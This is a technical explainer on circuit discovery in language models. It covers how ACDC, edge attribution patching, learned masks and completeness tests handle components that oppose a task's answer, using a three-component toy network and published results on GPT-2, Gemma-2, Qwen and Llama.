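Capping ratios at 100% hides overshoot. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) leave values above 100% uncapped in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, a study of refusal and sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In part of the work, they look for edges that reproduce how far the residual stream points in a "sycophancy direction", measured across the prompt.

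They report two figures for each circuit. F is the share of the effect that remains when only the circuit keeps its normal values. N, for necessity, is the share that disappears when they ablate only the circuit. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges had an F of 103.0% and an N of 87.3%. A larger circuit of 16,451 edges, all on complete paths from the input, had an F of 101.3% and an N of 87.4%.

F and N would be equal if contributions simply added up, but they differ. With the 3,000 edges running normally, switching the remaining edges back on lowers the measure from 103.0% to 100%. With the 3,000 edges ablated, switching the remaining edges on raises it from 0 to 12.7%. The small overshoot, which could also be noise, therefore doesn't show that the remaining edges oppose the behaviour in general.

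Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%, with no upper limit. A circuit at 300% would pass, so readers need the unclipped value to notice the problem.

### Checks for an artefact

When removing a component brings a circuit's output closer to the original, several further tests can help show whether the component opposes the answer or the measurement produced the improvement.

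1. Ablate the component in the intact network, then repeat the circuit test with several replacement values. A component that opposes the answer raises the task score when a researcher ablates it alone, whereas component k in the first example lowers it. If the improvement appears with zeros but not with outputs from matched prompts, the inserted values probably caused the error that the removal repaired.

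2. Calculate the distance on each prompt before averaging, as an absolute gap or a KL divergence, and count the prompts on which it shrinks. For ratios, report the denominators, and compare the average of the ratios with the ratio of the averages.

3. Remove random sets of equal size from the same circuit. If these removals improve agreement about as much, the chosen components are not special, and the circuit as a whole may be running on distorted inputs. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used random sets to check a circuit for refusal. Ablating its 3,000 edges changed the refusal score from 4.94 to −9.73, while ablating each of three matched random sets left it between 4.55 and 4.70.

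4. To rule out chance gains, choose the component on one set of prompts and measure the improvement on another, as Nguyen, Bair and Kolter did. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used separate questions to score edges, to choose the circuit's size and to run the final test, whereas the study of ambiguous sentences found and scored its circuits on the same sentences.

Repeating the search also helps. Makou and colleagues ran the same algorithm three times on inputs of the same kind and got circuits with different edges that worked equally well. If one run drops a component that other runs keep, its absence from that circuit is weak evidence about what the network uses.

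A real effect can fail one of these tests. A component that opposes the answer by the same amount on every prompt has no measurable effect under mean or optimal ablation, but zero ablation can still reveal it. A component that changes its contribution in response to lost information may, like k, support the answer in the intact network and oppose it inside the circuit. Varying the replacement values helps distinguish such a component from k. A response to lost information should persist, at least in part, under every value that removes that information, while k's harmful output depends on the particular value the researcher inserts.

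## How circuit-finding algorithms handle opposing components

When removing a component brings the output closer to the original network's, a researcher testing a circuit by hand can stop and look for the reason. A search algorithm makes thousands of removals by a fixed rule. Whether it keeps an opposing component depends on the metric, how much of the network is already ablated when the algorithm measures an edge, and how the algorithm treats negative effects.

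### ACDC step by step

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts from the whole network and shrinks it. It needs a set of prompts, a set of altered prompts that supply the replacement values, and a threshold τ above zero. It then works as follows:

1. Let the subgraph H be the whole graph G, and sort its nodes from output to input.
2. Take the next node and go through the edges that enter it, one at a time.
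3. Ablate an edge temporarily, which gives a smaller subgraph H′, and measure the KL divergence from the intact network again.
4. Remove the edge for good if KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ. Otherwise restore it.

If removing an edge lowers the divergence, the change is negative and therefore below any positive threshold τ, so ACDC always removes the edge, regardless of what it did in the intact network. ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, even if later removals would have made that edge useful again.

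In the three-component network, a adds 3 to the task score, b adds 2 and n subtracts 1.5. Suppose each component has a single edge to the output.

| τ | Order of tests | Change in KL divergence at each test | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | a, b, n | +0.356, +0.113, +0.021 | a, b, n |
| 0.03 | a, b, n | +0.356, +0.113, +0.021 | a, b |
| 0.03 | a, n, b | +0.356, +0.021, −0.017 | a |
| 0.15 | a, b, n | +0.356, +0.113, −0.109 | a |

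Only the lowest threshold keeps n. Ablating n changes the score three quarters as much as ablating b, but raises the divergence less than a fifth as much, because when a network is confident, overshooting the original score raises the divergence less than falling short of it. A threshold can therefore keep b but remove n.

In the third row, ACDC also removes b. Ablating b in the intact network raises the divergence by 0.113, almost four times the threshold, but ACDC has already removed n by the time it tests b, and removing b then corrects the overshoot. If ACDC tests b before n, it keeps b. The order also mattered in practice, as Conmy and colleagues got better results on one task when they went through the heads in increasing order of index.

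### What ACDC missed

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 small for the indirect object identification (IOI) task. With a threshold of 0.0575, the resulting subgraph contained nine heads, all from the published circuit, but neither of the negative name movers. With a threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges, including edges of both negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. It also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not documented, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues call these heads extraneous, but they warn that published circuits may be missing important edges, so some of the extra heads may belong in the circuit.

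When set to maximise the logit difference, ACDC didn't find the negative name mover heads at any threshold. This version of ACDC removes an edge if doing so lowers the logit difference by less than the threshold τ. Negative heads lower the logit difference, so removing an edge that carries this effect raises the logit difference. ACDC therefore removes the edge however small τ is.

A search for the highest logit difference also doesn't penalize subgraphs for exceeding the full model's logit difference. Some small subgraphs for IOI reached a logit difference above 15, while the model scored 4.11 on the same kind of prompt. A difference of 4.11 makes the right name about 60 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 15 makes it more than 3 million times as probable.

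Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC's edges matched those of published circuits, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference. On the task of completing a year with a later one, it scored 0.85 with KL divergence and 0.46 with the difference in probability between right and wrong years. On the Python documentation task, the choice of metric made almost no difference (0.98 and 0.97).

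Minimising KL divergence doesn't rule out overshoot. The table compares subgraphs for the documentation task.

| Subgraph | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| ACDC, minimising KL, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| ACDC, maximising logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, minimising KL, τ = 0.095 | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
| Circuit found by hand | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |

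The subgraph closest to the model on both measures has a logit difference 0.10 above the model's, even though ACDC found it by minimising the divergence. The subgraph that ACDC found by maximising the logit difference has a smaller logit difference than the model, because it lacks most of the edges. An average excess of 0.10 is far too small to explain the first subgraph's divergence of 0.33, so most of the remaining disagreement must come from other tokens or from differences between prompts that cancel in the average.

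On an induction task, where a small model has to continue a pair of tokens it has seen before, Conmy and colleagues found that the subgraphs generally had a lower KL divergence with zero ablation than with resample ablation. This surprised them, because they expected zeros to be more destructive. They suggest that zeros may disrupt opposing components more than helpful ones. That is possible, but the same difference appeared in networks whose weights they had shuffled, which have no trained mechanism for components to oppose. Zeros gave far worse results on the documentation task, where the KL divergence at the threshold of 0.067 was 3.35, compared with 0.67 for resample ablation.

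ACDC can also drop a component whose removal makes no difference at all. Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which two heads write x and y, and an MLP outputs

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With x = y = 1, the output is 1. Setting x to zero leaves it at 1, so ACDC removes the first head it tests. Setting y to zero as well would reduce the output to 0, so the second head stays. The circuit then agrees perfectly with the network on this input but contains only one of two components that do the same job. In the same way, ACDC could drop a backup head that makes no difference while the main heads are running.

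### Two other rules

Conmy and colleagues tried two rules that could keep an opposing edge because of its effect on the task score F. The first has the algorithm match the intact network's score, and removes an edge if

|F(H′) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ

Under this rule, the algorithm keeps an opposing edge if removing it would push the subgraph's score far enough above the intact network's, but removes the same edge if the subgraph's score is too low for that to happen. This causes the instability described earlier, because the subgraph's score can cross the intact network's within a single run.

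The second rule ignores the intact network's score and removes an edge only if its effect is small in either direction:

|F(H′) − F(H)| < τ

This rule seems to find opposing edges in the three-component network, where the effects are 3, 2 and 1.5 in any order, so every threshold up to 1.5 keeps all three components. On IOI, however, it recovered the published circuit much less well than KL divergence did, and less well than maximising the logit difference.

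Conmy and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that small errors accumulate. If 500 removals each lower the score by 0.005, the circuit ends up 2.5 logits short, although each removal is under a threshold of 0.01. The second rule does not become stricter as the score falls. ACDC's usual rule also looks at one step at a time, but KL divergence rises faster the further the score has already moved, so another step in the same direction becomes harder to justify.

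### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests, which is slow for a model with more than 30,000 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all the edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. In the notation of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, the score of the edge from component u to component v is

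(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L

Here z_u is the output of u on the normal prompt, z′_u is its output on an altered prompt, and ∇_v L is the gradient of a loss L with respect to the input of v. The score multiplies the change an ablation would make by the loss's sensitivity to that change. If L is the negative of the task score, edges with positive scores help with the task and edges with negative scores oppose it.

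EAP therefore gives every edge a signed score, and the researcher decides how to use the sign. Selecting edges by highest signed score adds opposing edges only after all the helpful ones, while selecting by largest absolute score includes strong edges of both kinds. Hanna and colleagues chose absolute scores. They say that signed scores would produce a circuit that does the task better, but would leave out components that matter because they hurt performance, such as the negative heads in IOI.

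The choice of L matters too. As the earlier derivation showed, the KL divergence has zero slope at the intact network, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues avoid this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, mixes the embeddings of the altered prompt, z′, with those of the normal prompt, z, in m steps and averages the slopes:

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L( z′ + (k/m)(z − z′) ), for k = 1 to m

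They use m = 5 steps. With KL divergence as the loss, the fifth step adds nothing because it is the normal prompt, where the slope is zero. At the other four steps, the output differs from the intact network's, so the slope can be nonzero.

These KL scores can also be negative, even though no single ablation of the intact network can lower the divergence. The network is usually less sure of the right answer on a mixed prompt than on the normal one. Moving an opposing component towards its normal value then makes the network even less sure and takes its output further from the original. For a numerical example, suppose that a, b and n contribute nothing on the altered prompt and that their contributions grow in proportion to the normal prompt's share of the mixture.

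| Component | Contribution | KL divergence if ablated alone | EAP score with KL | EAP-IG score with KL, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +3 | 0.356 | 0 | +0.347 |
| b | +2 | 0.113 | 0 | +0.232 |
| n | −1.5 | 0.021 | 0 | −0.174 |

If a researcher ranks the edges by signed score, n comes last. If they rank by absolute score, n comes close behind b, although ablating the edges puts n far behind b. Absolute EAP-IG scores can therefore favour an opposing component more than ACDC does, at least when contributions simply add up.

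In a real network, an edge's effect often depends on which other components are ablated. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of an edge while everything else runs normally. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates it while every component's activations are partly shifted toward their values on the altered prompt. Neither measures the edge's effect inside the finished circuit. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less when the name movers are ablated, so its score may be too large for a circuit that leaves out some of the name movers.

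The metric can also hide an opposing component before the algorithm ranks any components. Hanna and colleagues avoid measuring a difference in probabilities on tasks with a single right answer, because earlier work found that it can hide such components. In the three-component network, ablating n raises the task score from 3.5 to 5.0 logits, but the probability of the right answer only from 0.971 to 0.993.

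### How faithful the resulting circuits were

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Exact patching ablates each edge separately. Using absolute scores did not guarantee a faithful circuit. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, the faithfulness ratio of the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

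On another task, the model had to name the category of an object, for instance "gems" after "diamonds, and other". With KL divergence as the loss, EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while the EAP circuit was only about halfway to full faithfulness. Circuits based on exact patching were also less faithful than the EAP-IG circuit. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well because it left out important heads that lower performance. If so, it would be like the circuit {a, b} in the three-component example, which scores higher because n is missing.

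A circuit can contain both the name movers and the heads that oppose them and still be unfaithful to the model, because it can lack the edges that carry the necessary information to those heads. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

### Learned masks

Some algorithms, such as Edge Pruning and Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), choose all the edges together. They give each edge a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the edge unchanged and 0 ablates it. Training adjusts these values to keep the output close to the intact network's while making the circuit as small as possible. The algorithm then rounds each value to 0 or 1.

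Learning the masks together removes ACDC's dependence on the order of the tests, but the objective can still favour leaving out an opposing component. Suppose the objective in the three-component network is the KL divergence plus a penalty λ for each component kept. It equals 3λ for the whole network and 0.004 + λ for the circuit {a}, where the divergence is small because the contributions of the missing components, b and n, nearly cancel. For any λ between about 0.002 and 0.56, {a} minimises the objective, so even an algorithm that checked every possible combination would leave out b and n.

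### Two benchmark scores for two sets of circuits

In the benchmark MIB, CPR is the average faithfulness ratio over circuits of different sizes, and CMD is that ratio's average distance from 1. When building circuits, Mueller and colleagues pick edges by signed value for CPR and by absolute value for CMD, so a method's two scores can describe different sets of circuits.

Choosing edges by signed score can give very different circuits from choosing them by absolute score. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 using signed scores, which means those circuits do the task, on average, more than three times as strongly as the network. Using absolute scores, it had a CMD of 0.04, which means those circuits follow the network closely. No single set of circuits could have both scores, because a curve with an average of 3.20 must have an average distance of at least 2.20 from the line at 1.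 Both sets come from the same edge scores, so the gap is strong evidence that negative edges hold down this network's preference for the right name.

The two benchmark scores can also rank methods differently. The table shows results for multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, in Llama-3.1 8B. Node attribution patching (NAP) works like EAP but selects neurons instead of edges.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
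|---|---|---|
| NAP with integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| NAP | 1.69 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Random circuits | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The neuron-based methods find the circuits that do the task most strongly, but those circuits are much further from the network than EAP's are. EAP with mean ablation has a lower CPR than random circuits but ranks third of the six on CMD. Across all tasks and models, though, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG had the best average on both scores, so a method that estimates the effects well can do well on both.

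On IOI in GPT-2 small, UGS and EAP-IG had the same CMD of 0.03, but UGS had a CPR of 0.97 and EAP-IG had one of 1.85. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since UGS trains its masks to preserve the network's behaviour rather than to find helpful components. UGS would seem much worse if judged only by CPR, even though its training aims for a ratio near 1.

### Choosing how many positive edges to keep

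*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on this benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods in the circuit-finding track. The method with the best CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small combined three attribution methods with Edge Pruning, which started from EAP-IG scores. It reached 2.43, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. Both had a CMD of 0.03, so the higher task score brought no visible gain in closeness to the model.

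Of the entries, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) dealt most directly with the sign of edge scores. The researchers found that choosing edges by absolute score can include too many negative ones and make the circuit less faithful, so they reserved part of the circuit for positive edges. For a circuit of 1,000 edges and a ratio of 0.6, they first took the 600 edges with the highest positive scores, then filled the other 400 places by absolute score, regardless of sign.

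On validation data, this nearly halved the CMD for IOI in GPT-2, from 0.041 to 0.022, but it improved only three of the six combinations of model and task and worsened the other three. Combining it with a method that chooses the whole circuit at once by integer programming, instead of adding one edge at a time, slightly improved four of the six combinations on the public test data and worsened two.

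The best ratio also varied by model and task. With integer programming, GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 did better when at least 60% of the edges were positive. Gemma-2 did better with a minimum of 45% or less on two of its three tasks, and the ratio made no difference on the third. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the ratio needs tuning for each task, so their rule doesn't determine how many opposing edges a circuit should contain in general.

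They also tried removing edges whose sign was unreliable. They calculated each edge's score on ten random samples of the training prompts. The score was positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on the multiple-choice questions. They kept only edges whose average score was reliably above or below a threshold. The table gives results on validation data.

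| Model and task | CPR before | CPR after | CMD before | CMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, school science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

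The filter raised the CPR in all six cases but made the CMD worse in four, and more than ten times worse for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that an unstable sign may indicate a noisy score, which would fit the two cases in which the CMD improved. But an edge can also change sign because it helps on some prompts and opposes the answer on others, as head 10.7 does on ordinary text. Removing such an edge barely lowers the average task score, even though the network's output depends on it. The filter also removes weak edges whose sign is stable, and many of these together may matter, so the results don't show which removals made the CMD worse.

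## Tests of whether a circuit is complete

A search algorithm can drop components that the network uses and still return a circuit with a good faithfulness score. Researchers test the circuit's completeness to find such omissions. The two common tests can reveal a backup component missing from the circuit, but both can overlook omitted components whose effects cancel.

### Ablating the same components in the circuit and the network

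Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for their test with a network that has two identical paths, C₁ and C₂, joined by a logical OR, so it gives the right answer if either path works. A circuit consisting of C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. The omission becomes visible only when a researcher ablates C₁ from both the network and the circuit. The network can still do the task using C₂, but the circuit can't because it has no components left.

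The test applies the same idea to every subset K of the circuit C. It compares the circuit without K to the network without K, and the difference is the incompleteness score:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

A circuit is complete if this score is small for every K. When K is empty, the score is the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit must also be faithful, as Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. They also show that a complete circuit must contain all the backup components. In their example, B₂ takes over when B₁ is ablated. A circuit with B₁ but not B₂ fails the test because ablating B₁ damages the circuit but not the network. They think one can argue for or against this requirement.

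A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test. Wang and colleagues therefore chose K in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They took a whole class of heads, such as the name movers.
- They ran a greedy search ten times, adding heads to K one by one so as to make the incompleteness score as large as possible.

### The full and the naive circuit for indirect object identification

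Wang and colleagues applied the test to their IOI circuit and to a simpler one they call naive, which has no negative or backup name movers.

| | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 26 | 13 |
| Faithfulness gap | 0.46 | about 0.1 |
| Incompleteness, random K | small | much larger |
| Incompleteness, K a whole class | small | much larger |
| Incompleteness, greedy K | up to 3.09 | similarly large |

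The naive circuit has half as many heads as the full circuit but agrees with the network at least about as well. How much better it does is uncertain because the unit of its faithfulness score is unclear. Wang and colleagues give the score as 0.1 and call this comparable to the full circuit's. By their definition, the score is a gap in logits, and the full circuit's gap is 0.46. But if they meant a share of the network's score, the naive circuit's gap is 10%, which is close to the full circuit's 13%.

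This looks like the three-component example, in which the circuit {a} agrees better with the network than {a, n} does. The backups raise the score and the negative heads lower it, so the effects of omitting both may partly cancel. However, Wang and colleagues dropped both classes at once, and the naive circuit also has two fewer induction heads and one fewer duplicate-token head, so the comparison can't show what the negative heads contribute to the full circuit's gap. A researcher would have to drop the negative heads alone to measure that.

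Both the random subsets and the whole classes easily show that the naive circuit is incomplete. If K is the three name movers, the network keeps most of its score because of the backups, while the naive circuit has no known name-copying heads left. A random subset has a one in eight chance of containing all three name movers, so at least one of ten random subsets probably will.

The same two methods test the full circuit much less strictly, because it already contains eleven heads that copy names. If there are more such heads outside the circuit, a researcher would see their full effect only after ablating all eleven. Ablating a single class never does this, because the name movers and the backups are in separate classes, and a random subset contains all eleven only once in 2,048 draws. Gong and colleagues later found evidence that heads 11.1 and 11.6, which are not among the eight documented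 backups, also act as backups.

The greedy search did find large gaps. For at least one choice of K, the scores of the full circuit and the network differed by 3.09, or 87% of the intact network's score. The sets it found usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the sets had in common. The search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the full circuit has no advantage on the hardest version of the test.

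The set of heads in the full circuit may also differ between versions of the paper. The circuit has 28 heads in the abstract in the 2023 conference record, but 26 in the text these figures come from.

### Ablating the circuit and keeping the rest

The second test needs only one comparison. A researcher ablates the whole circuit and checks whether the rest of the network still does the task. If it does, the circuit must be missing something. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses this test and calculates the faithfulness ratio for the rest of the network, where a value near 0 suggests that the circuit is complete. Arora and colleagues used the same test in 2026 for circuits made of individual neurons.

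*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* also prefers this test, which measures how far the output moves when the circuit is removed. A larger distance counts as greater completeness. The paper prefers it because earlier work had found that the first test can be unreliable when too few subsets K are tried.

The second test is the special case of the first in which K is the whole circuit, so C \ K is the empty circuit and M \ K is the complement. In the example with two parallel paths, both tests show that C₁ is incomplete, because C₂ still does the task when C₁ is removed.

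### What both tests miss

The argument in this subsection is this text's own, except where it names a source.

Suppose that each component i adds a fixed amount cᵢ to the task score and that an ablated component adds nothing. Ablating K then subtracts the same terms from the network's score and from the circuit's, because every component of K belongs to both. The difference between them stays the same:

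F(M \ K) − F(C \ K) = F(M) − F(C)

This holds for every K, so the first test gives the same number for all 67 million subsets. That number is the shortfall the faithfulness test already measured. The second test gives it too, because the complement's score is F(M) − F(C). If the omitted components cancel each other out, the faithfulness gap is small, and so are the results of both tests.

In the three-component network, the circuit {a} leaves out b and n. The table compares the version where n is fixed with the version where n responds to a and b, with n = −0.3(a + b).

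| Circuit {a} | Network's score | Circuit's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| n fixed, nothing ablated | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| n fixed, a ablated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| n responsive, nothing ablated | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| n responsive, a ablated | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

With n fixed, the gap is 0.5 whether or not a is ablated. After a researcher ablates the circuit, the other components score 0.5 out of 3.5 (14%), which would usually count as a good result. Neither result suggests that the circuit lacks a component worth 2 and another worth −1.5.

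When n responds to a, the first test does detect the omission. Ablating a makes n oppose the answer less, so the network still scores 1.4 while the circuit scores 0. The second test also gives 1.4, which is 40% of the original score. Neither result shows which components are missing, or that one of them opposes the answer.

More generally, any change in the gap comes from interactions between K and the omitted components. The gap can change if ablating K changes what an omitted component does, or if the omitted component changes how much K matters. An omitted backup interacts strongly with the component it replaces, so these tests are good at finding backups, but they are poor at finding components that contribute the same amount regardless of what else is running.

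The second test can also miss an omission when the only component left out is an opposing one. For example, the circuit {a, b} omits n and scores 5.0 instead of 3.5. Ablating a and b leaves only n, which scores −1.5 if it is fixed and 0 if it is responsive, because a responsive component then has nothing to oppose. The rest of the network doesn't do the task in either case, so the circuit passes even though its score is 1.5 too high. A faithfulness test would detect the overshoot, but a researcher who took the second test as separate proof of completeness would conclude that n doesn't matter.

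Niels and Iván had described a related case in which one component, A, does the task perfectly and two others always output +1 and −1. These two cancel when both are present, but the output is wrong if only one is. The circuit {A} passes the tests for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Niels and Iván point out that Wang and colleagues' test only removes components from the circuit and never checks whether adding one would improve it.

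They draw a different lesson from their example, though. They see the two constant components as unnecessary, and it troubles them that the circuit with all three components also passes. That view is reasonable for components whose output never varies, because mean ablation would leave that output unchanged. It is less convincing for a pair such as b and n, if the outputs of both depend on the prompt.

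In the same example, the circuit {A, −1} counts as incomplete, and removing −1 makes it complete. This is odd if completeness means that nothing is missing, because a researcher can pass a test meant to find missing components by removing a component. The result follows from the definition, which requires the circuit's score to be close to the network's.

The minimality test doesn't prevent this. Wang and colleagues count a component v as necessary if there is some set K for which ablating v as well changes the circuit's score substantially:

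|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

Removing each head in the IOI circuit changed the score by at least 1% of the network's logit difference for some K. But because the test uses the absolute value of the change, a rise counts the same as a fall. In the circuit {a, n}, ablating n changes the score by 1.5, so n passes as necessary even though the circuit matches the network more closely when n is ablated. The test helps detect inactive components, but it can't show whether an opposing component should stay in the circuit.

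### Testing the omitted components directly

A simple way to avoid cancellation is to ablate each omitted component on its own in the intact network. With n fixed, ablating b lowers the score from 3.5 to 1.5, and ablating n raises it from 3.5 to 5.0. The two effects can't cancel because each comes from a separate run. With n responsive, the same ablations give scores of 2.1 and 5.0, so both omissions are still obvious.

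For the IOI circuit, this check would take one run for each of the 118 heads outside it. A researcher should report each head's effect with its sign, not only the total, which could be close to zero if positive and negative effects cancel. For the naive circuit, the check would reveal the negative heads, because Wang and colleagues found them in much the same way.

Single ablations can miss components that are weak individually but matter together, such as the brakes that Gao and Gao found. It therefore helps to ablate the omitted components in groups as well, keeping those that raise the score separate from those that lower it. Single ablations also miss a perfect backup, because removing it alone has no effect while the main component is running. The completeness tests can find such a backup but miss fixed contributions that cancel, which single ablations can find, so a researcher needs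 both.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* looks at how the direction of patching affects which components a search finds. It treats the edges that enter a component B as inputs to one of three kinds of gate:

- **AND:** B has an effect only if all its inputs are active. Ablating one input is as harmful as ablating all of them.
- **OR:** B has its full effect if at least one input is active. Ablating one input does almost nothing, but ablating all of them removes the effect.
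- **ADDER:** Each input adds its own share, and each ablation reduces the effect further.

Most searches use noising. They start from a run on the normal prompt, insert values from an altered prompt, and keep the edges where this changes the output. Denoising searches instead start from a run on the altered prompt, restore normal values, and keep the edges where this changes the output.

Noising finds every edge of an AND gate, because altering one input is enough to break the gate. It can miss edges of an OR gate, because the other inputs keep the gate on. Denoising finds every edge of an OR gate, because restoring one input is enough to switch the gate on, but it can miss edges of an AND gate, where restoring only one input has no effect. Both methods find the edges of an ADDER gate.

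The search algorithm also affects how many of the difficult edges are found. According to the paper, greedy searches such as ACDC and learned masks such as Edge Pruning find some OR edges with noising, just as ACDC kept one of the two heads in the toy transformer. Edge attribution patching finds none, because it estimates each edge's effect while the other inputs are still active.

The paper combines noising and denoising by comparing the circuits they produce. It labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. It checks these labels by ablating one or two inputs of the same component in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with 30 repetitions for each component. The results matched what the definitions predict. For AND edges, removing two raised the KL divergence about as much as removing one. For OR edges, removing one had little effect. For ADDER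 edges, removing two had a clearly larger effect than removing one.

The labels are reliable only if the two circuits are similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method will mislabel them as AND. The paper therefore uses circuits with about the same number of edges. It reports that the combined method produces circuits with good faithfulness and completeness. It also finds that OR gates usually join several backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths with different functions that are all necessary.

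For these gates, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness differs from the smallest circuit with the best possible completeness. Both need every ADDER edge, but the first also needs every AND edge and only one edge from each OR gate, while the second needs every OR edge and only one edge from each AND gate. One edge from each AND gate is enough because the paper measures completeness by how much damage ablating the circuit does, and ablating one input breaks an AND gate. A circuit can therefore get the best completeness score while leaving out components that the network needs.

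Opposing components don't fit easily into this scheme. By the paper's definition, an ADDER gate has its greatest effect when all its inputs are active. In the three-component network, the output is the sum of a, b and n, but the output is greatest when n is ablated. The claim that noising finds every ADDER edge depends on each input raising the output, and the previous section showed that ACDC can drop n even though the contributions are summed.

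Denoising makes n easier to see. We again assume that all three components contribute nothing on the altered prompt. The table gives the KL divergence we calculated for each change, measured from the output of the run before the change.

| Component | Ablated in the normal run | Restored in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.356 | 0.855 |
| b | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| n | 0.021 | 0.258 |

With noising, n has only about a fifth of b's effect. With denoising, it has about three fifths, because the altered run starts with no preference between the answers. The responsive version gives the same value for n, since denoising inserts n's output from the normal run.

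Denoising may therefore help to recover omitted opposing components as well as backups. But if noising drops n and denoising keeps it, the method labels it an OR edge, which could misleadingly suggest a backup path, since n doesn't replace anything. A single ablation in the intact network would distinguish the two, because removing n raises the score and removing an ordinary backup doesn't.

### Conditional co-ablation

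Gong and colleagues (July 2026) look for the missing backups more directly, by asking which components become more important once a known part of the circuit, the primary set S, is removed. For IOI, S is the three name movers.

They first prove that scores from the intact network can't always answer this. In their construction, the primary set supplies a signal q, which is 1 when S is running and 0 when it is ablated. A backup with activation a contributes to the logits in proportion to

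q + (1 − q)a

When q is 1, the value of a makes no difference, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient is zero, as for a component that does nothing. When q is 0, the whole contribution depends on a. We cannot distinguish the backup from an irrelevant component by measuring it alone in the intact network, but we can if we ablate S first.

Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), therefore measures each candidate u twice:

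score(u) = E(effect of ablating u when S is already ablated) − E(effect of ablating u in the intact network)

E measures the size of a change in the logits as gᵀΣg, the weighted variance from the approximation for KL divergence. Subtracting the second term removes the importance a component already had with S intact, so a high score means that the component became more important when S was removed. For the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 forward passes on each prompt and no gradients.

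On IOI, the eight heads with the highest scores included only four of the eight documented backups, and the top twenty included about six. This is still a large improvement over ranking heads by their effect in the intact network, which put none of the documented backups in the top twenty.

### How much the added heads completed the circuit

To measure completeness, Gong and colleagues compare how the network and the circuit respond when S is ablated:

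D(C) = |(F(M) − F(M \ S)) − (F(C) − F(C \ S))|

The first bracket is the drop in the network's score, and the second is the drop in the circuit's score. The experiment started with a primary circuit that lacked the backups, then added eight heads chosen in different ways.

| Circuit | Incompleteness D |
|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.474 |
| Primary circuit and 8 random heads | 0.499 |
| Documented circuit | 0.300 |
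| Primary circuit and the top 8 by CoAx | 0.236 |
| Primary circuit and the 8 heads with the largest effect after S is ablated | 0.181 |

Adding the CoAx heads halved the incompleteness and gave a better result than the documented circuit. Adding random heads didn't help, so the improvement isn't simply due to the circuit's size.

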